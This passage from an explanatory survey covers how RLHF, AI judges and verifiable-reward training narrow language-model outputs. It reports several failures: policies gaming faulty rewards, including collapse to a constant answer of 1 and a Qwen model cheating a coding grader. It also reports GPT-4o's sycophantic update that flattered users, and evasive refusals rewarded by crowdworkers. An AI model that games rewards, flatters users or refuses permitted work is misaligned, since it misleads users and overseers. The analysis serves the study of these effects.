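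Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is to the baseline. Randomly paired answers to different requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look extreme, although Jiang and colleagues describe this range as a reference for the scale and not a matched comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lowest averages between models in *Artificial Hivemind* are at about that level, so they give little sign of shared ideas, but the highest are well above it.

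Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated ideas. For ordinary pairs of answers to one request, Jiang and colleagues had reported 61%, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different-idea pairs, so the excess is real but much smaller than the original comparison suggests. It does not seem to be limited to older models, since the average similarity among one model's answers was again about 0.8 in the 2026 replication.

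### A taste for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the loss of diversity to the preference data. They argue that annotators systematically favour familiar text, as findings in cognitive psychology would suggest, and report evidence of this "typicality bias" in preference datasets.

A small addition to the earlier theory shows why even a slight bias could matter. Suppose the reward is true quality q plus a bonus for text that the starting policy already finds probable:

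r(y) = q(y) + w · log π₀(y)

Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + w/β) · e^(q(y)/β)

Equally good answers keep their starting odds relative to each other unless the bonus is applied, which favours the more common ones. Suppose three equally good jokes have starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and w is 0.1. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 2, and the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%. At β = 0.02 the exponent is 6, and the first joke's probability rises to 95%.

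This bias is an unusual flaw in the reward because it need not make any single answer bad. A larger reward model trained on the same labels would learn it just as well. The bias would also affect methods that use the comparisons without reinforcement learning, which weakens the case that the algorithm is the cause. It doesn't explain the large losses of diversity that occur before any preference training.

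### One model at every stage

Olmo 3 allows a direct test because its developers released the model after each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues took 16 samples per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries and stories to mathematics and code. They followed two main versions, Think, which reasons before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A third version, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

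| Embedding diversity, base model = 100 | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 38 | 62 | – |
| After DPO | 34 | 39 | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 38 | 34 | 93 |

Most of Think's loss of diversity came before any training on preferences or rewards. Its supervised data came from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the supervised Think model and recovered some diversity when it was trained on responses from a wider range of sources, but DPO then removed much of what it had regained. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data affects the stage at which diversity is lost, though both versions end at a similar level.

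Reinforcement learning reduced diversity only slightly on average, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity in that stage alone. RL-Zero scored high on diversity, but its variants solved between 50% and 61% of those problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

These results rule out the claim that reinforcement learning causes all of the narrowing, or even most of it in every model. They don't rule out RLHF as a cause, because the main Olmo 3 versions had no stage of reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences. DPO is the nearest equivalent, and it reduced diversity by 23 points in Instruct. The supervised stage isn't independent of reinforcement learning either, because the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with it, and a student that imitates a narrow teacher will copy the narrowness.

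This helps explain the contrast with the 2023 experiments. Kirk and colleagues' supervised summarisers had learned from summaries by many people, and their outputs still varied widely when RLHF began, so RLHF had plenty of diversity left to remove. Their study has no scores for the pretrained model, so it can't show how much diversity supervised fine-tuning had already removed. Think had lost nearly all the diversity it would lose in training before preference training started.

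### Absent, or merely unlikely

A policy can stop giving an answer under ordinary prompts but still be able to give it. Sampling alone is a poor way to tell whether the policy has lost an answer, because one with a probability of 1% will be missing from 50 independent samples about 60% of the time.

Karouzos and colleagues tried to recover diversity by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell, by 18% on GSM8K for example, but diversity barely changed. They conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and that changes at inference time alone can't fix it. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is broader than the test, which changed only whether the model reasoned.

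Changing the prompt has a larger effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models that they were poets known for startling imagery, then asked them for metaphors on 12 topics. The effective number of dimensions along which a single model's answers varied rose from 17.4 to 28.9. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change the researchers could not distinguish from chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled. The researchers did not assess the quality of the metaphors.

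*Verbalized Sampling* proposes another approach, which is to ask a model for several responses at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. Once the model has written the most typical joke, it has to make the second one different. The user or a program then picks one of the five at random according to the stated probabilities.

The stated probabilities may not contribute much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original prompt with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, the plain request covered 92.4% of the correct ones with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 92.8% with GPT-4o, while the original prompt covered 89.3% and 77.6%. Part of that gap came from where the instruction was placed. When the plain request also went into the system prompt (the standing instructions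 that precede a conversation), it did slightly worse than the original.

The metaphors for time are consistent with this. In the new answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, 26 of the 37 things that models compared time to appeared only in answers that offered a list. Much of the lost variety is therefore still available to users who know to ask for alternatives, but it is effectively lost to those who ask once and take the first answer.

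### How much narrowing is wanted

Some loss of diversity is intended, because training should make bad answers rarer. Karouzos and colleagues report that a 2025 workshop paper found more diversity in preference-tuned models when it filtered outputs for quality.

Karouzos and colleagues tested the argument on tasks with checkable answers. They measured diversity among all responses and among only the correct ones, then calculated how much of the fall in diversity remained when errors were excluded. Less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so almost all of the loss there came from removing wrong programs. The figure was 38% on another programming set, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on instructions with strict formatting rules. The comparison is imperfect because it needs at least two correct responses to a prompt, and for a weaker model those prompts will tend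 to be the easier ones. Correct programs were also more alike when compared by structure than when compared by embeddings.

Even a real loss of diversity may do little harm when a task needs only one right answer. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24% but improved Think's by only 0.4%, because Think's answers were nearly all alike. But Think's accuracy with a single answer was already 93%, higher than the base model's accuracy with the most common of 16.

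No check can separate errors from variety in stories, and the trade-off between quality and diversity looks different there. An AI judge preferred the fully trained Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories in 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A reader who asks for one story is clearly better off with the trained models, though a thousand readers making the same request will get much the same few stories.

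Whether a model's answers are too similar also depends on how much people's answers vary. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that often uses it could be reflecting the human writing it was trained on. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers for comparison, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

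## Long training runs against AI judges and against checkable answers

Comparing finished models shows how much variety training has removed, but not when that variety was lost or what else went wrong during training. Long runs provide more evidence on both, and they are practical when a machine supplies the reward. The machine may be an AI judge, whose errors a policy can exploit, or a program that compares a final answer with the known one. The program is nearly always right, so if a failure also appears in runs that use it, a faulty judge can't be the whole cause.

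### Getting a reward from an AI judge

RLAIF follows the same procedure as RLHF, except that a language model replaces the human labeller. Developers can also leave out the reward model and prompt a language model to score each response during training. The prompt may contain a rubric, a list of criteria such as "the story has a clear plot". The judge can give one score for the whole rubric or compare responses on one criterion at a time.

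Rewarding a policy for agreement among its own answers requires no separate judge. The policy answers the same question many times, and each response that matches the most common answer earns a reward of 1.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) mentions that AI judges favour text they wrote themselves and that their choices depend partly on the order of the responses. Shuffling the responses averages out the order bias but not the judges' preference for their own text. That preference matters most when the judge is a copy of the policy.

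### Constitutional AI and its stock reassurance

The best-known early RLAIF project was Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to train an assistant to handle hostile prompts well without human labels about harm. A supervised model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful output. A feedback model was given the conversation, one of 16 written principles picked at random, and the two responses as options A and B. The probabilities it assigned to A and B became the label, so a 70–30 split counted as 0.7 rather than 1. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained one preference model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning against it.

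Some models that were trained for too long were too harsh with the user. Others added boilerplate, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to their answers to most hostile prompts. In one printed example, the prompt asks whether white people are superior to other races. The model gives a good answer, saying no and explaining why, but then tells the user that they are worthy exactly as they are and offers to listen. This reassurance would fit a person in distress, and it appeared in answers to prompts of all sorts.

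One of the 16 principles was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. A kind closing line, like the platitudes in the SuperHF models, probably improves a response's chance of being chosen, whatever the question was.

Training on human labels had also produced a stock reply. Anthropic's assistant trained on human judgements of harm often gave replies like "I can't answer that", because crowdworkers had rewarded evasion. Its harmlessness rating fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because it grew more evasive while the new raters had been told to prefer explained refusals. The models trained on AI labels were almost never evasive, but over-training them produced a different habit.

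The researchers tried several remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers and used many principles instead of one. They also softened the labels, because the feedback model nearly always assigned probabilities close to 0% or 100% when it reasoned step by step before choosing. Limiting these probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly, and limiting them to 40–60% helped more.

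The loss for a reward model suggests why softer labels help. If the label for a pair is t, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by log(t/(1 − t)), which is 4.6 for a label of 99% and 0.41 for a label of 60%. At β = 0.1, a difference of 4.6 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 10^20 under the best policy, while a difference of 0.41 multiplies them by 58. Softer labels therefore keep a small preference for kind closing lines from becoming an overwhelming one. But Bai and colleagues judged all of these remedies by reading samples, and did not report how often the stock phrase appeared or at what training step it appeared.

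### Agreement as a reward

A model's most common answer to a mathematics problem is correct more often than a single sampled answer, so agreement with it is an appealing reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested how long this reward stays useful. At each step, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 16 problems 32 times each and earned a reward of 1 for every answer that matched its most common answer to that problem. A control run rewarded answers that matched the known correct ones instead.

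On DAPO, a set of 17,398 hard problems, the two runs improved at about the same rate at first. The run trained on agreement peaked after 400 to 600 steps. Its accuracy on separate test problems was then roughly twice the starting model's and about 75% of what the control eventually reached. After that its accuracy collapsed, while the control kept improving. At 16 problems a step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, so the policy had seen only about half the set, and no problem more than once.

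The reward rose sharply as accuracy fell, and the KL divergence jumped at the same point. By step 1,200 the policy answered every problem with 1, surrounded by fragments of text. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5 (the correct answer is eight), it wrote "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

A policy that always answers 1 is perfectly consistent, so it earns the highest possible reward on every problem. The KL penalty's weight of 0.001 was too small to prevent this. If a policy's answers agreed 60% of the time, switching to a constant answer would raise its reward by 0.4, enough to offset the penalty on 400 nats of KL divergence.

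The proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) predicts a milder outcome. It treats each problem separately and shows that training on majority votes drives the probability of the initially most likely answer to 1, so a policy could still answer 12 to one problem and 7 to the next. Shafayat and colleagues saw this when they trained on only 30 competition problems. On nearly every problem, the policy settled on one answer, and accuracy stayed high. They conjecture that with so few problems, the policy soon agrees with itself on each one, and the reward then provides no further training signal. With a steady supply of new problems, giving the same answer to all of them is an easier way to guarantee agreement than solving them.

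Even the milder outcome is harmful when the majority is wrong. Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. In a vote of 32 samples, the wrong answer wins about 60% of the time, and each win makes the next more likely. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that rewarding variety with a bonus that treats all answers alike doesn't change their order, so the right answer can stay among the samples but can't overtake the wrong one. Keeping it there still has some value, because a verifier could pick it out later. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a safeguard, TTRL-Guard, that detects when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes established.

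Accounts differ on what happens to the reasoning. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also finds that policies trained on majority votes end up giving the same wrong answer, but their working stays largely structured. The policies did about as well on programming and general knowledge tests after the collapse as before it. This may be an earlier stage of what Shafayat and colleagues saw. Once the final answer no longer depends on the working, nothing in the reward keeps the working coherent, which leaves only a weak KL penalty.

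Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- They stopped early, using known answers for 1% of the problems to find the peak.
- They trained on the easiest third of the problems. Three passes over these caused no collapse, probably because the reward quickly reached about 0.9 and left little to gain.
- They took the majority answers from the starting model once and never updated them. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy.

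The last result is the most informative because labels from the starting model contain many errors, but the policy can't change them and no constant answer would match them.

### Openers, rubrics and stray tokens

A judge that reads the response can reward it for merely looking like an answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a policy trained against a generative judge shrank its responses to short opening phrases.

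In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used two methods to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short fiction. In the standard method, a judge gave each story one score against a fixed rubric. The reward rose steadily to near its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against its starting model levelled off early, at 55% to 65%.

In the researchers' own method, a frozen copy of the starting model compared the stories in each batch two at a time on a single criterion, and a story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 steps, they added a new criterion and gave it half of the total weight.

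| | Repetition score | Final entropy, start = 100 | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.51 | – | – |
| Fixed rubric, one score | 13.58 | 73 | 57.5% |
| Growing rubric, paired comparisons | 7.52 | 93 | 73.9% |

The repetition score counts repeated sequences of words, so lower is better. It rose by 18% under the fixed rubric and fell by 35% under the growing one, so training against an AI judge doesn't have to make text more repetitive. Motwani and colleagues report only one score for each model and don't show how much scores vary between runs. They also didn't measure repetition with only one of their two changes, so we can't tell whether the comparisons or the changing criteria made the difference.

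Some of the stories written under the fixed rubric also contained stray tokens. In one, a few underscores, a plus sign and a hash appear where the text should say how long a reporter had covered small-town oddities. The rest of the passage is fluent. A judge that gives a whole story a single score can easily miss such a small flaw. The researchers don't say how many stories had one.

The figure of 100 steps came from runs that each trained a policy on a single criterion. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. This is the usual over-optimisation curve, with the single criterion, such as "plot coherence", as the proxy. Adding a criterion at that point changes the reward before story quality falls much.

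With the growing rubric, the policy was still improving after 1,000 steps, and by step 1,300 it won about 75% of comparisons, averaged over five runs. Three professional annotators judged 500 pairs each and preferred its stories over the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons. Results from other AI judges were less clear. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained policy in 59% of direct comparisons but gave it a slightly lower rubric score than the starting model (40.0 against 40.8).

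### What happens when the reward is right

Researchers who train on checkable answers usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 is close to 1 for any problem that the policy solves even occasionally: it is 92% when p is 1%, and 23% when p is 0.1%. The two can therefore move in opposite directions. Here is an invented pair of problems:

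| | Chance on easy problem | Chance on hard problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found this pattern in a real run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with eight attempts at each problem and no KL penalty. These are its averages on two harder sets of problems, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench:

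| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Over the last 15 epochs, accuracy rose by 0.4 points and pass@256 fell by 4.6 points. The success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on new problems of the same kind stayed at about 72%. This is ordinary overfitting, and since accuracy never fell, there is no sign of over-optimisation in the strict sense.

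The loss came from training on problems the policy could already solve. By the end, it solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16% at the start. Further updates on such problems can't raise their pass@256, but they still concentrate the policy on the solutions it already produces most often, and this carries over to other problems. When Chen and colleagues updated only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on the difficult sets rose above the starting model's. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

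Chen and colleagues argue that this training can teach a model something new, although other researchers have taken the fall in pass@256 as evidence that it can't. Of the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, a fair number became solvable during training, most of them early on. The average hides these gains because an even larger number of problems went from solvable to unsolvable, leaving the policy able to solve fewer overall.

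They also propose a method that gives most of the weight to problems with no successful attempts. It matched or beat the starting model's pass@256 on all four test sets but lost some accuracy, scoring 37.1% on OlympiadBench, compared with 39.6% for a standard method. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on the AIME 2025 competition, is three problems out of 30. All these results come from one training set and models of one size.

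Pass@k also measures variety only indirectly, because a policy that repeated one correct solution to each problem on every attempt would score 100% at every k.

### Two ideas in 119 samples out of 128

Some tasks have a checkable result but no single right answer. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose research ideas and rewarded it based on the results of real experiments. In one task, the model proposed ways to improve the code for training a small language model. An automated system wrote the code for each idea and ran it for 25 minutes. The reward was 1 divided by the final loss, or 0 if the code failed.

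Before training, 51 of 128 sampled ideas proposed either replacing one type of normalisation layer with another or averaging the model's weights over recent checkpoints. After 68 epochs, 119 of 128 did. The average reward had risen from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each batch showed no upward trend. The model's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, and Si and colleagues think this is why the model drifted towards short reasoning and simple ideas.

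This is unsurprising, because the policy maximises its average reward and better ideas earn only slightly more than safe ones. The unmodified code reaches a loss of 3.255, which would earn 0.307. The best idea from a separate search with a stronger model reached 3.141, which would earn 0.318. An idea that good would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to earn as much on average as a trivial change that always works.

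That can't be the full explanation, because the second task had a wider spread of rewards. That task's reward was the accuracy of a small model after training with the proposed method. The standard code reached 48% and the best idea from the search reached 69.4%, so an idea that good would have earned a higher average reward than the standard code even if it failed three times in ten. Yet the average score rose from 25% to 34% without any improvement in the best score.

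The model did not fool a judge in either task. The experiments measured what they were meant to measure, but the researchers wanted one excellent idea, while training optimised the average across ideas. They tried showing the model its earlier ideas, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas. None of these gave a clear gain in the first few epochs, so they stopped those runs early.

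### Entropy collapse and how to slow it

Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in policy entropy towards zero during training. It can happen even when the reward is accurate, as the theory of concentration predicts.

Mode collapse also stops learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind many of these runs, samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one by how far it scores above the group's average. If all the scores are the same, the policy learns nothing from that group. With eight attempts at a problem that the policy solves half the time, all the scores match in fewer than 1% of groups. This rises to 43% at a success rate of 90%, and to 92% at a success rate of 99%. A policy that writes nearly the same story eight times has the same problem, because the judge has no real difference to reward.

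Developers have several ways to slow the fall:

- **Reward entropy directly.** This keeps rare choices alive, but bad ones as well, hence the gibberish in the 2019 experiments with GPT-2.
- **Loosen the limit on increases.** If an update can raise a token's probability by at most a fifth, a token at 80% can reach 96%, while one at 1% can reach only 1.2%. Raising the upper limit alone gives rare tokens more room.
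- **Learn more from failures.** Making a wrong answer less likely spreads its probability over many alternatives, whereas making a right answer more likely concentrates it. On OlympiadBench, a method that gives successes less weight ended with a pass@256 of 74.6% in Chen and colleagues' comparison. The plain method ended with 68.7%, and the starting model had 78.5%.
- **Stop sooner, or skip solved problems.** With the same method, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on MinervaMath from 77.9% to 79.4%, and lowered accuracy from 38.9% to 36.0%.
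- **Change the target.** Motwani and colleagues kept 93% of the starting entropy with their growing rubric. When they kept the paired comparisons but used all the criteria from the start, entropy fell to 83% within 300 steps.

A KL penalty, the obvious remedy, worked poorly in these runs. At a weight of 0.001, it didn't prevent the collapse on majority votes. When Motwani and colleagues added a KL term to their method, the trained policy beat the starting model 50.5% of the time, compared with 73.9% without the term, so it had gained almost nothing from training.

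Long runs can stay stable. The run with the growing rubric lasted 1,300 steps, and the control run on known answers was still improving on DAPO after the majority-vote run had collapsed. Step counts are a poor measure of a run's length, though, because the number of responses per step varies. Chen and colleagues' 20 epochs took only 140 steps, but each step covered 1,024 problems, so the policy wrote about 1.1 million responses. The run that ended in a boxed 1 produced about 600,000 responses over 1,200 steps. Stable accuracy is also weak evidence that responses remain varied. In Chen and colleagues' run, accuracy held steady while pass@256 fell, and nobody measured pass@256 in the DAPO control run.

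Collapse does not always produce low entropy. After the majority-vote run failed, its final answer never changed, but the text around that answer was close to random, so its token entropy was very high. A developer watching only for a fall in entropy would have missed the collapse.

### Which failures need a faulty judge

Motwani and colleagues derive a formula that helps to separate the causes. Suppose the policy writes two responses to a prompt and the judge picks one. On average, the pick is better than a random choice between the two by

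gain = μ · ν

Here μ is the average difference in true quality between two responses, and ν is how far the judge's rate of picking the better one exceeds 50%, with large differences counting for more. If the responses differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gain from selection is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, the gain is −0.02, so selection lowers quality. For small, idealised updates, the improvement from reinforcement learning is also proportional to μν. A misleading judge makes ν negative, but progress also stops when μ reaches zero, however good the judge is.

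In these runs, quality crashed only when the reward was faulty. When answers were checked against known solutions, accuracy rose or levelled off but didn't collapse. Some faulty rewards didn't cause a crash either. Training was stable when the reward was based on the starting model's majority answers, which were fixed and often wrong. Judging by these runs, a crash requires an error in the reward that the policy can exploit more easily than it can improve at the task.

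In theory, when a model gives the same stock answer or phrase to unrelated prompts, the cause is the reward or the starting policy. In these cases the reward looks responsible. The preference model in Constitutional AI seems to have rewarded reassurance whatever the prompt, and majority voting rewarded the answer "1" whatever the problem. A program that checks answers gives almost no reward for a constant answer, because the right answer changes with the problem. However, it doesn't check the working, so it wouldn't discourage a stock style of reasoning.

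The repetition score rose under one AI judge and fell under another arrangement, which suggests that the design of the reward affects repetition. But neither Chen and colleagues nor Si and colleagues report a repetition score for runs with checkable answers, so the comparison is incomplete.

As theory predicts, a model's answers to a single prompt can become less varied even when the judge has no flaws. This happened when the reward was based on correct answers and when it was based on the results of real experiments.

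## Repeated habits in released chatbots

Outsiders can rarely trace a chatbot's repeated phrases to their cause, but OpenAI has published accounts of two unwanted habits in its own models. Several successive models used goblin metaphors too often, and a GPT-4o update flattered users. OpenAI attributes each habit to a reward used in training, and the product still worked in both cases.

### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

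OpenAI first clearly saw ChatGPT's habit of using the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of both words asked to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but doesn't give the share of responses that contained either word. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed at the time.

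A bigger rise came with GPT-5.4 a few months later. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, and the system prompt for the Nerdy one called for a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

The prompt alone might explain part of that. To see whether training also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored those that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

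Comparing responses to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks attract both goblins and high scores. But it doesn't show that the word itself raised the scores, because a response with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing the goblin with a plainer image and rescoring the response would separate the two effects, but OpenAI reports no such test and doesn't say how much higher the scores were.

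The rewards for responses that mention goblins need not have been much higher. Under the formula for the best policy, a bonus equal to the penalty weight β multiplies the odds of a response by e, about 2.7, close to the reported rise for "goblin". If one response in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before training, the change would add only about 0.0001 nats to the KL divergence. That fits OpenAI's remark that the habit crept in without the usual warning from an evaluation or a training metric.

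### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. For example, if the share of responses with a goblin rose from 1% to 3% under the Nerdy prompt, the share without the prompt might rise from 0.01% to 0.03%. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so training that makes a word more likely in one setting can easily make it more likely in another.

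OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. It reuses some model-written responses for supervised fine-tuning, so a tic that training has rewarded appears in the examples, and the model learns it again by imitation. The company found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the rise came from this loop.

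Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested whether a habit trained under one system prompt spreads to others in small open models. They used supervised fine-tuning on responses that all mentioned goblins, and changed only the system prompt. When they trained under the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, with a mention rate 62 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model under "You are a helpful assistant", the rate was 56% under that prompt and 39% under others.

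The order of training mattered too. These figures are averages over three training prompts:

| Goblin training | Mention rate under the training prompt | Average under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under the chosen prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under the chosen prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

(In the middle row, the first figure is for the prompt that the other two models trained under.) Training under a distinctive prompt didn't spread the habit by itself, but it strengthened the habit everywhere in a model that already had it. This could reconcile the experiment with OpenAI's account if OpenAI's ordinary assistant already had a slight tendency to mention goblins. OpenAI says the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1.

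Reinforcement learning may also spread habits more readily than supervised fine-tuning. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen on coding problems with a grader it could cheat, using only a system prompt about being an expert programmer. After training, Qwen cheated in 50% of responses with that prompt, 42% with no system prompt, and 54% with a prompt that told it not to cheat. However, cheating raised the reward far more than a goblin metaphor would, and a programmer prompt is an ordinary setting for a coding problem.

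*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) provides separate evidence that a judge's quirk can reach a policy through scores alone. The researchers had small models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model, made to prefer one animal, such as elephants. Although the rules kept the animals' names out of the lists, the policy's own preference shifted towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid set-ups. The shifts were small. A mid-range shift changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and the animals the models chose hardly changed. In two set-ups, the effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the score that differed between judges with different favourite animals.

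### What OpenAI changed, and what outsiders can check

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins from future training and filtered out data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses excluded.

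As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in its Codex instructions never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the published prompt. Public amusement at the instruction seems to have prompted OpenAI's explanation, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

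The instruction addresses the habit rather than its cause. Zhao and colleagues tried to get closer to the cause with a KL penalty on how far the model's responses without a system prompt move from those at the start of training. With the penalty, Qwen still mentioned goblins in 61% of responses under the prompt it trained on, but the average in other settings fell from 39% to 4.5%.

The public Codex instruction is evidence that the habit was real enough for OpenAI to intervene. *Goblin mode 24 hours later* reports that LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, also saw the rise in its own traffic. The post also describes about an hour of failed attempts to get the GPT models to mention a goblin in simple one-message chats, with and without the Codex instructions. This doesn't contradict OpenAI, since a habit can become several times more common and still be too rare to find in an hour.

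OpenAI is the only source for the evidence about the cause, which includes the reward audit, the mention rates during training and the contents of the fine-tuning data. The company has little obvious reason to invent an embarrassing mistake, and the evidence is consistent. However, it published no run in which only the reward changed. It also removed the reward and filtered the data together, so a drop in creature mentions in later models won't show which of the two mattered more. Nor does it explain why the reward gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned creatures.

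### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated chatbot praised almost any idea and supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

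The second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May with more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses.

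Changing the weights can have this effect even if neither reward gets worse. Suppose a candid reply scores 2.0 on the primary reward and 0 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering one scores 1.5 and 1.0. The candid reply leads by 1.50 to 1.38 when the primary reward has three quarters of the weight, but the flattering reply leads by 1.25 to 1.00 when the weights are equal. If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the best policy goes from favouring the candid reply by 3.5 to 1 to favouring the flattering one by 12 to 1.

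OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The small group of users who were given the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched it because the users' response was positive.

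By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish how often the model flattered users or results from a training run without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward. If the explanation is right, the reward may have predicted users' immediate reactions quite well, and the mistake was to treat those reactions as a measure of good advice. Similarly, labellers liked the 2019 summarisers that copied their source text more than the researchers did.

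### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

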